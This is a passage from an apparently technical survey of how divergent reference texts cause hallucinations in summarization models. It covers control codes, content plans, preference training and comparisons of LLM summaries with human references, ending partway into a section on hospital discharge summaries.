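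They also compared this with deleting the unsupported words from the references and training an ordinary model on the result. People judged 86.1% of that model's sentences factual, compared with 76.6% for the three networks. Its sentences were shorter, though, averaging 12.0 words instead of 14.6, and expressed fewer table cells, 4.07 instead of 4.46. For example, it described Wayne Dynes, the historian and encyclopedist, only as "a professor". Deletion also left broken sentences in the training data, and the model's sentences were less fluent.

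Rebuffel and colleagues also tried Filippova's overlap code on ToTTo's uncorrected sentences. This model had the highest PARENT precision of any they tested, 77.6, but people judged only 32.4% of its sentences factual. It had learned to copy table entries without forming sentences. For a voltage regulator, it wrote "Output voltage range 1.25 - 37 - 37." A list of copied entries gets a perfect overlap score because every word comes from the table. The researchers add that too few training pairs had the cleanest code value for the model to learn what a clean sentence looks like. The human ratings cover only a few dozen outputs per model.

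### Codes for property advertisements

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items, such as a house and its number of bedrooms. *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (Hashem, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses graphs of houses in Melbourne, with the estate agents' advertisements as references. One advertisement announces an auction on Saturday at 1 p.m., but a model trained in the ordinary way announced the auction of the same house for Saturday at 11 a.m. As in the missing-year example, the model had learned to add a time without learning which time was correct.

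The researchers measured support with BARTScore, which uses a BART model to estimate how likely the reference is given the facts in the graph. They divided the training pairs into three equal groups and gave them control codes for low, medium or high hallucination. They combined these codes with contrastive learning, which trained the model to tell a house's advertisement from those of other houses. The table shows the percentage of texts that FactCC, a consistency classifier, accepted. GenWiki, their other dataset, pairs Wikipedia text with graphs.

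| Training | Houses | GenWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.5 | 79.9 |
| Codes only | 53.0 | 82.0 |
| Contrastive learning only | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Both | 63.6 | 82.9 |

The codes helped a little on both datasets, but on the house dataset nearly all of the gain came from contrastive learning. A coarse label is probably less useful when most of the references are poor. FactCC classified only 48.5% of the house references as consistent, so even the best third may contain a lot of unsupported content.

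Hashem and colleagues also found signs that a large language model copies divergence from examples in its prompt, without any training on them. They asked ChatGPT to write advertisements for 1,000 houses, giving it zero to three of the original advertisements as examples. BARTScore, where values closer to zero are better, fell from −2.39 with no examples to −3.04 with three. For 50 houses, ChatGPT counted the unsupported facts, and their share rose from 26.7% to 34.6%. The researchers write that FactCC scores fell too, but their figures show a small rise, from 71.0 to 73.9.

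### Codes in large language models

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, applied control codes to Llama 2 models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Whereas Filippova sorted existing references, they created unfaithful answers by switching off 100 retrieval heads, the parts of a model that copy information from its input. The resulting errors resembled those the models make on their own. They then fine-tuned the models to write the faithful answers after a positive code and the unfaithful ones after a negative code.

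The negative code is also useful when the model answers. At each step, the program computes the model's raw scores for the next word under both codes and combines them:

$$(1 + \alpha)\, s_{\text{positive}} - \alpha\, s_{\text{negative}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

A word that the model favours mainly when it is imitating an unfaithful answer becomes less likely to be chosen. On five question-answering datasets, the average faithfulness score given by a checking model rose from 73.0 with ordinary fine-tuning to 82.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 82.3 for GPT-4o. The 12.84% gain given in the paper's introduction is relative, and the absolute difference is 9.4 points. The training data, the codes and the decoding all changed together, so this comparison doesn't show how much the codes contributed. On one dataset, the share of the reference answers' claims that the model included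 fell from 47.9% to 42.1%, another case in which better support came with less content.

Two methods from 2026 steer the model only while it writes, so they need no labelled references. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) has the model check candidate passages for unsupported words, then discard and rewrite the ones that look risky. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) raises the probability of words that the source supports. One version sets the size of the boost by comparing the model's predictions for the next word with and without the source, much as Filippova did to label her training data.

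## Planning the content before writing the summary

With a content plan, the model lists what its summary will mention, then writes the summary from the list. A program or a person can compare the list with the source and delete unsupported items before the model writes the summary. A control code gives one label to a whole reference, so a developer can't see which details the model is about to add.

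### Entity chains

In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Narayan, who had helped build XSum, and other researchers used a simple kind of plan called an entity chain. It lists the names, dates and numbers in a summary in the order in which they appear. Nobody has to write the chains by hand, because a program can extract them from the references. For each training pair, the program puts the chain in front of the reference, with one marker before the chain and another before the summary. The model learns to write the combined text. If $c$ is the chain, the loss becomes

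$$-\log \hat p(c \mid x) - \log \hat p(y \mid x, c).$$

The first term trains the model to plan from the source, and the second trains it to write from both the source and the plan. The researchers used this objective in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

When the model summarizes a new article, it first writes a chain. A program then deletes every entity that the article doesn't contain, and the model writes the summary from the shortened chain. The table shows how this could work for the invented article about the swimming pool.

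| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Article | The council in Marlow Bay voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool. A new roof would have cost £2 million, the mayor told reporters. |
| Predicted plan | Marlow Bay, 1960s, £2 million |
| Summary from the predicted plan | Marlow Bay is to close its 1960s swimming pool instead of paying £2 million for a new roof. |
| Corrected plan | Marlow Bay, £2 million |
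| Summary from the corrected plan | Marlow Bay is to close its swimming pool instead of paying £2 million for a new roof. |

The program checks only whether the article contains an entity, so it would also have deleted "1930s", which is true. Deletion therefore applies the stricter of the two standards in the dispute over true additions.

The researchers tested planning on XSum, CNN/DM, SAMSum (summaries of chat conversations) and BillSum (summaries of US bills). They report that it made summaries more specific about entities on all four datasets and gave the best ROUGE scores to date on XSum and SAMSum, but they don't claim the best ROUGE on CNN/DM. CNN/DM's references also contain far fewer unsupported names than XSum's, so a program has less to delete.

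Summaries generated from plans with unsupported entities deleted were more faithful than those of the best earlier systems, according to both automatic measures and human judges. The human judgements are the better evidence, because deleting unsupported names from a plan almost guarantees a higher share of supported names in the summary, whether or not the rest of the sentence is right. ROUGE is a poor measure of faithfulness here, as it was in the XSum audit.

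### Why deletion works, and when it fails

In the missing-year example, 60 of 100 references add a year that the article omits. Their plans contain the year too, so the loss is lowest for a model that puts a year in 60% of its plans. Planning alone therefore doesn't make the model more faithful. But in the training data, a summary contains a year exactly when its plan does. If a program deletes the year from every predicted plan, the model should write all 100 summaries without a year, even though nobody removed or corrected any references.

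This depends on the chains matching the references, including the references' mistakes. Suppose the extraction program misses the year in 10 of the 60 references. Then 50 references have chains with no year, but 10 of those references still include one. A model that samples its output after training on these pairs would add a year to about 20% of its summaries, even if the program deleted every year from the plans.

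Cleaning the training chains but not the references would be worse. All 100 chains would lack a year but 60 of their references would still add one, so the model would learn that a summary may include a year even when its plan doesn't. A developer should either remove unsupported items from both the chain and the reference, or leave them in both and delete them from the model's plans later.

The second option is filtering, which Narayan's team also tried. They kept only the XSum pairs in which the article contains every entity in the reference. This left 62,700 training pairs, or 31% of the total, far fewer than Nan and colleagues kept with a filter that ignored dates and numbers. Filtering makes the model less likely to plan an unsupported entity, and deletion removes any it still plans.

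### Plans made of questions and answers

The corrected plan for Marlow Bay contains only the town and the sum. It fits the faithful summary in the table, but it fits "Marlow Bay is to spend £2 million on its swimming pool" equally well. An entity chain doesn't constrain how its entities relate, so it does little to prevent intrinsic hallucinations.

*CoPERLex* (2025) gives an example from summaries of legal cases. Without a plan, a model gave a lawsuit's filing date as its settlement date. With an entity plan, the model misidentified the filing date as the date of an intervention in the case. A check of entities would have passed both summaries because the date was in the source. The paper proposes plans made of events rather than entities, which record who did what, and shows that a user can edit them to change the summary.

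In *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022), Narayan and colleagues used question-answer pairs as the plan. A plan for the false summary might pair the question "How much is Marlow Bay to spend on its swimming pool?" with the answer "£2 million". The sum is in the article, but not as the answer to that question.

To make these plans, a question generator produces far more questions about each reference than the plan needs, and three filters then choose among them:

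- The round-trip filter has another model answer each question, and keeps the pair only if it returns the intended answer.
- The rheme filter favours questions that ask for the new information in a sentence, not for what the sentence takes as known.
- The coverage filter picks a set of pairs that together cover as much of the reference as possible without repetition.

Each answer comes before its question in the plan because that order gave better results. The model can write the whole plan and then the summary, or alternate between writing a few questions and writing the sentence that answers them. It can also learn planning and summarizing as separate tasks, but then it writes no plan before the summary, so there is no plan to edit.

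These filters check the question-answer pairs against the reference, so they don't remove questions that only the reference can answer. A separate step does this by trying to answer each question in the model's plan from the source and deleting those it can't answer. Narayan and colleagues found that this step raised the summaries' entailment scores but lowered their ROUGE scores and made them less informative. The step also depends on the question-answering model, and in the XSum audit a similar score based on question answering hardly correlated with faithfulness.

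Even a fully supported plan doesn't guarantee a supported summary. Human judges counted the plan items that the summaries left out or contradicted, and the pieces of information in the summaries that weren't in the plans. The entity-chain model can also depart from its plan.

Some later systems limit what a plan can contain. In Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues' *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024), one of two models makes its plan by copying questions from the input, where a program has already attached questions to each passage. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) describes a method whose plan consists of passages selected from the source, so the plan can't include anything the source lacks. The model then writes each sentence from the passages chosen for it and the sentences already written, but it can still misread a passage or add to it.

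### When the plan itself is wrong

Editing a plan is easiest when its items are names that a program can look up. Grenander, Varia and colleagues (*Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, 2025) tested plans on much harder material, short stories and television transcripts of about 7,600 tokens each. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Without a plan, it made mistakes such as treating one character as two people, inventing a scene in which the heroes repeat a siren noise, and moving a gift to the wrong point in the story. Deleting unsupported entities would not have fixed these mistakes, because the characters, the siren and the gift are all in the story.

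The researchers compared plans made of questions and answers, plans listing the story's main events, and plans combining the two. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the event lists for the training data. In the "plan first" versions, the trained model wrote the plan and then the summary. In the "separate tasks" versions, it learned to write both but wrote only the summary when tested.

Two of the researchers then read five stories and split each summary into minimal claims. The table shows the percentage of claims the story supports, the percentage of the story's main events the summary covers, and the percentage of plan items that appear in the summary.

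| Plan | Claims supported | Events covered | Plan items in summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 46.8 | n/a |
| Questions, plan first | 68.0 | 36.8 | 70.0 |
| Questions, separate tasks | 78.4 | 56.4 | 14.0 |
| Events, plan first | 74.1 | 43.2 | 91.7 |
| Events, separate tasks | 74.2 | 57.0 | 71.9 |
| Events and questions, plan first | 71.3 | 37.7 | 97.8 |
| Events and questions, separate tasks | 77.4 | 64.1 | 64.8 |
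| Events written by Claude | 84.6 | 74.2 | 87.8 |

None of the kinds of plan that Phi-3.5-mini learned to write changed faithfulness much, and the small differences mean little with only five stories. The models that wrote event plans first followed them closely, but more than a quarter of their claims were still unsupported. Grenander and colleagues explain that the plans contained hallucinations about as often as the summaries did. Some plans were also so long that they left little room for the summary, which lowered coverage.

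The experiment tests planning without the deletion step, so it isn't evidence against editing a plan. The last row comes closer to a test of editing. When the researchers replaced Phi-3.5-mini's event plans with Claude's, the share of supported claims rose from 74.1% to 84.6%. About 15% of the claims were still unsupported, because the model tended to follow the plan for a while and then start inventing content.

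Claude wrote the training plans from the reference summaries, not from the stories, and the replacement plans seem to have been written the same way. If so, Phi-3.5-mini had the advantage of an outline of the reference, which no system would have for a new story.

The researchers also report that over 98% of the items in Claude's plans were faithful, but they checked the items against the reference summaries. A plan extracted from a divergent reference could pass that check while repeating all of its unsupported details. This is probably less of a problem for SQuALITY, the dataset of short stories, because skilled writers wrote its summaries for the dataset, but it would be serious for XSum.

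### Question plans for tables

Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints*, applied question plans to TaTA, a dataset of tables with one-sentence descriptions in English, several African languages and other languages. A program dropped any question-and-answer pair containing a number that wasn't in the table, so that the question generator's mistakes wouldn't spread to the descriptions. The same rule would drop a pair whose number came from a divergent reference. But if the number stays in the reference, the model learns to write numbers that its plan doesn't mention, as with the cleaned chains above.

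On the English examples, support scores rose from 0.513 to 0.523 with plans, as measured by a model trained to imitate human judgements. Haussmann calls this significant and says an increase of 0.1 is quite large, but the increase was 0.01. FactKB, a second automatic measure, rose from 0.24 to 0.28, though its correlation with human judgement on this dataset was only 0.22. Nobody rated the outputs by hand, and the English training set had only 902 examples.

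Across all languages, the same small model scored 0.552 without plans, 0.542 with plans translated into the target language and 0.525 with English plans. Machine translation had introduced errors into the training plans, and the models didn't rely closely on the plans they wrote. Checking the numbers also couldn't catch some errors, such as one model's claim that a figure had "increased from 15 percent to 15 percent".

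### Plans in large language models

A large language model can write a plan from an instruction alone, so the plan no longer has to come from a dataset's references. *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation* (Godbole, Monath and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes about a person or thing from web search results. A model first outlines the paragraphs and then writes search questions for each one. A separate question-answering model looks for the answers. If it finds no confident answer to a question, the system keeps the question and marks it "unanswerable", which signals to the writing model that the information is missing.

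Asking a strong model to plan doesn't necessarily improve its summaries. Grenander and colleagues found that prompts telling Claude Sonnet 3.5 to plan before summarizing worked worse than a prompt asking only for the summary. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared eight reasoning strategies and three reasoning models on eight datasets. Explicit reasoning strategies often brought summaries closer to the references but could weaken their grounding in the source. The reasoning models, which reason internally before they answer, showed the opposite tendency. Giving them a larger reasoning budget didn't reliably help and sometimes made the summaries less consistent with the source. Yuan and Zhang attribute such failures to over-elaboration, where a model adds material instead of compressing what it has. These strategies don't include a program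 that checks each item against the source and deletes the unsupported ones, the step that made entity chains useful.

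## Zero-shot summaries by large language models compared with the references

Models trained with filtering, control codes or content plans mostly still learn from a dataset's references. Starting in 2020, several teams asked people to compare references with summaries by large language models, and on the common datasets people usually preferred the models' summaries. Many of these models were used zero-shot, with only an instruction, so they had not been fine-tuned to imitate the dataset's references.

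### Learning from preferences instead of references

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The references were the posters' own summaries, and the filtered dataset had 123,169 posts. Posters know the whole story, so their summaries can easily include details missing from the post. Like Kang and Hashimoto, the researchers object that the ordinary training loss pushes a model to reproduce bad references along with good ones.

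They first fine-tuned a model on the references in the ordinary way. Then they showed people pairs of summaries of the same post, including references, and asked which was better. With the answers they trained a reward model, which gives a post $x$ and a summary $y$ a score $r(x, y)$. If people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

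The loss is about 0.31 if the preferred summary scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the summarizer $\pi$ to increase

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model after ordinary fine-tuning and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. A reference with an invented detail is now just one candidate, and people can reject it. The references still have some influence through $\pi_0$, so these models are not zero-shot.

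In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences over the references, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only ordinary fine-tuning. They preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences about 65% of the time, even after controlling for the greater length of its summaries.

In one post, a man asks for advice about a first date at the beach and says he is "really nervous and excited" and "a bit scared". His own summary says "terrified". The model trained on preferences wrote "a bit nervous and excited", which is closer to the post but understates how nervous he was.

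The largest improvement was in coverage, so unsupported content only partly explains the preference for these summaries. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human summaries for ordinary fine-tuning, and better references might have brought some of the same gain.

The researchers also found that people preferred the first three sentences of a CNN/DM news article to its reference summary. After checking by hand, the researchers generally agreed.

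### GPT-3 on recent news

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems that stood in different relations to the references:

- BRIO was the best fine-tuned summarizer at the time, with one version trained on CNN/DM and another on XSum.
- T0 had learned many tasks from instructions, and its training data included both datasets.
- The GPT-3 model, text-davinci-002, had learned to follow instructions, including some for summarizing, but as far as the researchers knew not from these datasets.

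They asked GPT-3 to summarize each CNN article in three sentences and each BBC article in one, to match the style of each dataset. GPT-3 might have seen the old test articles in training, so they collected 100 new ones from each outlet, published between March and June 2022.

BRIO's XSum version wrote useless summaries for about 30% of the BBC articles, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". XSum's script removes each article's first sentence, so BRIO never learned to summarize a complete article. The researchers looked for a better summary among BRIO's other candidates. If they found none, they removed the article's first sentence and ran BRIO again, which often produced false statements.

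For each outlet, 60 crowd workers judged five articles each, so three people judged every article. They chose the best and worst summaries according to what they would like to see when browsing the web, and were given no definition of quality. The table shows the percentage of articles for which a majority chose each system, and ROUGE-L for 500 older test articles per dataset.

| System | CNN, best | CNN, worst | CNN, ROUGE-L | BBC, best | BBC, worst | XSum, ROUGE-L |
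|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36 | 24 | 31.4 | 20 | 56 | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8 | 67 | 28.5 | 30 | 29 | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58 | 9 | 24.7 | 57 | 15 | 20.6 |

Annotators often chose BRIO's BBC summaries as the worst because the summaries were misleading or incorrect. However, all three annotators agreed that GPT-3 was the best for fewer than 30% of articles. GPT-3's sentences averaged 27.7 words for the BBC articles, compared with about 20 for the other two systems.

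People preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of models trained on the references, but the comparison did not include the references themselves. It also shows how much the trained models learned from their datasets. About 12% of the words in BRIO's CNN summaries were not in the article, compared with 25% in its BBC summaries, and the references in XSum, the BBC dataset, use far more new words than CNN's. For GPT-3, the share was about 16% on both.

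### Why scores based on references failed

GPT-3 had the lowest ROUGE scores on both datasets in the table, although people ranked it first. It scored below the usual baseline of copying an article's first three sentences. On Newsroom, the only one of the four datasets that T0 had not trained on, T0 no longer beat GPT-3. A high score therefore depends partly on learning the style of a dataset's references.

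In the Reddit experiment, ROUGE had already become less useful as models improved. It agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models with ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when they came from models trained on preferences.

Goyal and colleagues tried five automatic measures of factual consistency, which check a summary against its article, and none matched people's ranking of the three systems on both datasets. On CNN/DM these measures often scored GPT-3 below the fine-tuned models, though the researchers rarely found a factual error in its summaries. Two of the measures, FactCC and DAE, were classifiers trained with references as examples of correct summaries, so they could pick up faults in the references.

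On XSum, GPT-3 scored better than the fine-tuned models BRIO and PEGASUS on most of the measures. Its DAE score was 0.64, compared with 0.30 for BRIO and 0.36 for PEGASUS. We would expect this if XSum's references teach models to add unsupported content. But GPT-3 also reused more of the article's wording on XSum than the fine-tuned models did, and the measures tended to give higher scores for copying.

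### What people thought of the references

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate the references as well as the models' summaries. They tested ten large language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and Tsinghua University, along with PEGASUS and BRIO, on 100 XSum articles and 100 CNN/DM articles. Three crowd workers judged each summary as faithful or not and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

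The table gives the averages for some of the systems. "Instruct Davinci" is the largest GPT-3 model with instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks written as instructions. "Five examples" means the prompt contained five articles from the dataset's training data with their references.

| Writer | XSum, faithful | XSum, coherent | XSum, relevant | CNN/DM, faithful | CNN/DM, coherent | CNN/DM, relevant |
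|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| PEGASUS, fine-tuned | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 | 0.94 | 3.94 | 4.40 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 0.80 | 2.78 | 3.52 | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3, five examples | 0.69 | 4.69 | 4.03 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Instruct Davinci, zero-shot | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
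| Instruct Davinci, five examples | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 |

Workers judged only 37% of XSum's references faithful. The figure in the 2020 audit of BBC summaries was also low, at 23.1%. CNN/DM's references were more faithful, but they were less coherent than all the other summaries except plain GPT-3's, because they were originally bullet points. One reference about a handbag doesn't mention the brand, Hermès, until its last sentence.

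The fine-tuned models were more faithful than the references they had learned from on both datasets, so they did not amplify the references' unsupported content. But they were still much less faithful on XSum than on CNN/DM.

Instruction tuning mattered more than size. Plain GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, often ignored the instruction. After summarizing the handbag article, for example, it added a question about the article's main idea. An instruction-tuned model that Zhang and colleagues believe to have only 350 million parameters wrote more coherent and relevant summaries on both datasets. They suggest that the advantage could come from training on human preferences, training on many tasks or the quality of the summaries used in instruction tuning, but OpenAI had not published the details needed to test this.

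They also tested how reference quality affects the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness. On XSum, the rank correlation between systems' ROUGE-L and faithfulness scores was −0.27, so systems that matched the references better tended to be less faithful. When they replaced the references with summaries by hired writers, the correlation became much more positive.

### Showing the model five references

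The two Instruct Davinci rows give the most useful comparison for studying divergence, because the model, test articles and raters' instructions were the same and both prompts asked for one sentence on XSum. With five XSum references in the prompt, the share of faithful summaries fell from 97% to 77%. It also fell for the two smaller instruction-tuned models, from 96% to 85% and from 81% to 63%.

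Examples in the prompt don't always make summaries less faithful. On CNN/DM, five examples barely changed Instruct Davinci's faithfulness and raised plain GPT-3's from 76% to 99%, probably because they made the task clear. Faithfulness fell on the dataset whose references contain more content that their articles don't support. ChatGPT's house advertisements also contained more unsupported facts when Hashem and colleagues included estate agents' advertisements in the prompt.

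However, the model didn't train on these five references, so the result shows that models imitate divergent examples but doesn't test the loss argument. The examples also changed the style. Coherence on XSum rose from 4.41 to 4.83, and a model imitating BBC introductions may make more errors because it rewords more. Zhang and colleagues did not try five faithful summaries in the same style, which would have separated the effect of unsupported content from the effect of style. They also picked the XSum examples by hand from articles of 50 to 150 tokens, and articles that short may support even less of their references than usual.

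### Summaries commissioned from writers

Zhang and colleagues hired six experienced freelance writers to find out whether the references were poor because people summarize badly. Three writers each summarized every one of 100 articles in around 50 words, as if for a newsletter. They earned $4 per summary and took about 12 to 15 minutes on each. For XSum, they received the complete article, including its opening sentence.

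Crowd workers judged 93% of a sample of the writers' summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the original references and 98% of Instruct Davinci's summaries. The writers' summaries also scored higher than the references on coherence (4.39 against 3.59) and relevance (4.26 against 3.45). People who are given a full article and asked to summarize it rarely add unsupported content. The dataset references therefore score low mainly because of how the dataset builders paired texts, not because of a limit on human ability.

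Six annotators then compared 100 pairs of summaries, one by a writer and one by Instruct Davinci, without knowing which was which. Both sets averaged just over 50 words. Overall, the annotators liked them equally, but they agreed little more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07). Each had a stable preference for one style or the other.

Instruct Davinci copied longer phrases from the articles than the writers did, averaging 12 words compared with 2, and only the model copied whole sentences. Copying makes it easier to stay faithful, so the model's slightly higher faithfulness score doesn't necessarily reflect better comprehension. One annotator, who had also been a writer on the project and reworded heavily, still preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time.

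### "Summarization is (almost) dead"

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, drew a much stronger conclusion. They compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with references and fine-tuned models on five tasks, using 50 new items for each. People preferred the large language models' summaries on every task. Annotators then counted the hallucinations in the references and in GPT-4's summaries. The table gives the counts and the share that were extrinsic.

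| Task | References, total | References, extrinsic | GPT-4, total | GPT-4, extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news article | 13 | 62% | 8 | 50% |
| Several news articles | 62 | 73% | 5 | 40% |
| News, English to Chinese | 15 | 33% | 16 | 38% |
| Dialogue | 15 | 53% | 5 | 40% |
| Computer code | 46 | 89% | 9 | 33% |

The references contained 151 hallucinations and GPT-4's summaries contained 43. By these percentages, about 107 of the references' hallucinations were extrinsic, compared with 17 of GPT-4's, so added information accounts for most of the gap. Nearly all of the gap comes from two tasks, summarizing several news articles and summarizing computer code. For translated news summaries, GPT-4 had one more hallucination than the references.

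Pu and colleagues conclude that most conventional summarization research is no longer necessary. But they built their test sets largely with the methods used for older datasets such as CNN/DM, so their references probably had the same faults. The counts are also raw totals, which would favour shorter summaries, and only two annotators worked on each task. The researchers themselves call for new references written by human experts. Without commissioned summaries like those of the freelance writers, their results can't show that GPT-4 summarizes better than a person who is trying to summarize the source.

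### The reply from 2026

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) argue that asking raters for a single overall preference rewards fluent writing and hides missing content. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on harder material than single news articles: Chinese web novels, research papers, groups of news articles, videos of scientific talks and EU laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 items, three crowd workers ranked the reference and the five models' summaries, and rated each on four qualities.

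The references ranked above each of the models in 66% to 90% of comparisons. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5 higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher on coherence. When Liu and colleagues had people write new summaries that the models could not have seen in training, the human advantage on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.

This conflicts with the earlier results, though the studies' references differ as much as their models do. EU summaries are official documents, and editors condensed the novels, whereas XSum's references are the opening sentences of news stories. The studies also selected workers differently. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test that required their ratings to match experts' ratings, and the researchers excluded anyone who later diverged too far from the other workers. This makes the ratings more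 consistent, but they reflect the experts' standards more than ordinary readers' tastes.

Liu and colleagues return to the dispute over true additions. They define a hallucination as a claim that no credible source can verify, so they test whether a summary is factual rather than faithful to its source. Four automatic methods split the summaries into claims and checked them against outside sources. The references scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models' summaries. When the claims were checked against the source alone, the references scored below the models' average only on the research papers, whose references are news stories that explain the science to the public.

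Outside checking may also favour the references because many of them are published texts. A checker searching the web could find the reference itself, or articles based on it, and count its claims as verified, an advantage that a model's new summary does not have.

### What the comparisons say about divergence

Instruct Davinci's XSum summaries were faithful 97% of the time, compared with 57% for PEGASUS. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of PEGASUS's divergent references, because the two models also differ in size, pretraining and how much they copy. Instruct Davinci's instruction tuning may also have included carefully written summaries. A cleaner test would fine-tune the same model separately on XSum's references and on commissioned summaries of the same articles. FaithDial's edited replies allowed a similar comparison for dialogue.

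The evidence that scraped references are poor is much stronger than the evidence that models write better summaries than people. Separate teams with different annotators found this on Reddit posts, news and code, and people also preferred a model's sentences to the references on WikiBio. Model summaries tied with commissioned human summaries of news, and in 2026 people still did better on longer and more specialized sources.

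The comparisons also show that removing divergent references from training is not enough. Feng, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factual Consistency of News Summarization by Contrastive Preference Optimization*, collected summaries from models in the GPT, GLM and LLaMA families. ChatGPT and GPT-4 labelled 2,645 of 6,166 XSum summaries (43%) and 1,362 of 4,114 CNN/DM summaries (33%) as containing an unsupported or contradictory sentence. These figures are approximate, since the labels had a balanced accuracy of only 76.7% against human judgements of 160 summaries, compared with 64.2% for the best older detector.

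### How researchers measure current models

Since 2023, the company Vectara has published a ranking of models by how often their summaries contain unsupported content. Each model summarizes the same articles, and a classifier called HHEM compares every summary with its article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the classifier rejects, so it depends on the classifier's mistakes as well as the model's.

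According to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, the leading models had become hard to tell apart on the original 1,000 articles. The new test has over 7,700 articles, including texts on law, medicine and finance. Vectara says it designed the test to challenge models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it keeps the articles private. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* reports an update in May 2026 and article lengths from 50 to 24,000 words. The ranking also lists how often each model answers and how long its summaries are, because a model can lower its hallucination rate by writing less or refusing difficult articles.

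*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that both trained classifiers and language models used as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. It introduces FaithJudge, in which a language model judges a new summary after being given several summaries of the same article that people have marked for errors. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that this method agrees with human labels much more closely than trained classifiers or judging without examples. However, people must first annotate summaries of every article in the test, which makes adding new articles laborious.

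*Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tested models that explore databases and report what they find, which is a different task from summarizing an article. It counted only findings that were factual but could not be derived from the data the model had received. The rate was zero for most models, 0.85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.08% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In hospital data, a query sometimes returned only part of a patient's medication list, and models added other drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the condition. These guesses resemble BART's true additions in summaries of BBC articles, but a doctor could not safely rely on them.

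The errors that remain in summaries are often harder to spot than a wrong name. Feng and colleagues list invented cause and effect, overgeneralization, added details and speculation presented as fact. In one article, detectives believe a murdered man was a target because someone thought he had a lot of money in his house. A model wrote that he was a target "due to having a large amount of money". It also called him a 58-year-old father of three, which the excerpt in the paper doesn't support. Liu and colleagues also list shifted quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order, and say such errors are common in claims that combine or reason from several parts of a source.

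## Hospital summaries: fine-tuning large language models on corrected examples

The freelance writers whom Zhang and colleagues hired rarely added anything to an article, perhaps because they had little else to work from. A doctor who writes up a hospital stay often knows things that the notes don't record. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why a summary contains facts that its source lacks. Other reasons include that the fact may be in a part of the record that the dataset's builders left out of the source, or that the plan may have changed shortly before the patient went home. The researchers stress that these additions usually aren't errors by the doctor.

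Two teams studied the problem with records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital's discharge summaries include the Brief Hospital Course, a section for other doctors, and instructions for the patient. One team used the Brief Hospital Course as the reference and the notes from the stay as the source. The other used the Brief Hospital Course as the source and the patient's instructions as the reference, so it judged the instructions against the kind of text that had contained unsupported content in the first project.

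### Rewriting the unsupported sentences

Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) used the records of 47,553 patients in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*. An average hospital stay had 29 notes totaling about 7,500 tokens and a reference summary of 370 tokens. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests in the reference summaries also appeared in the notes.

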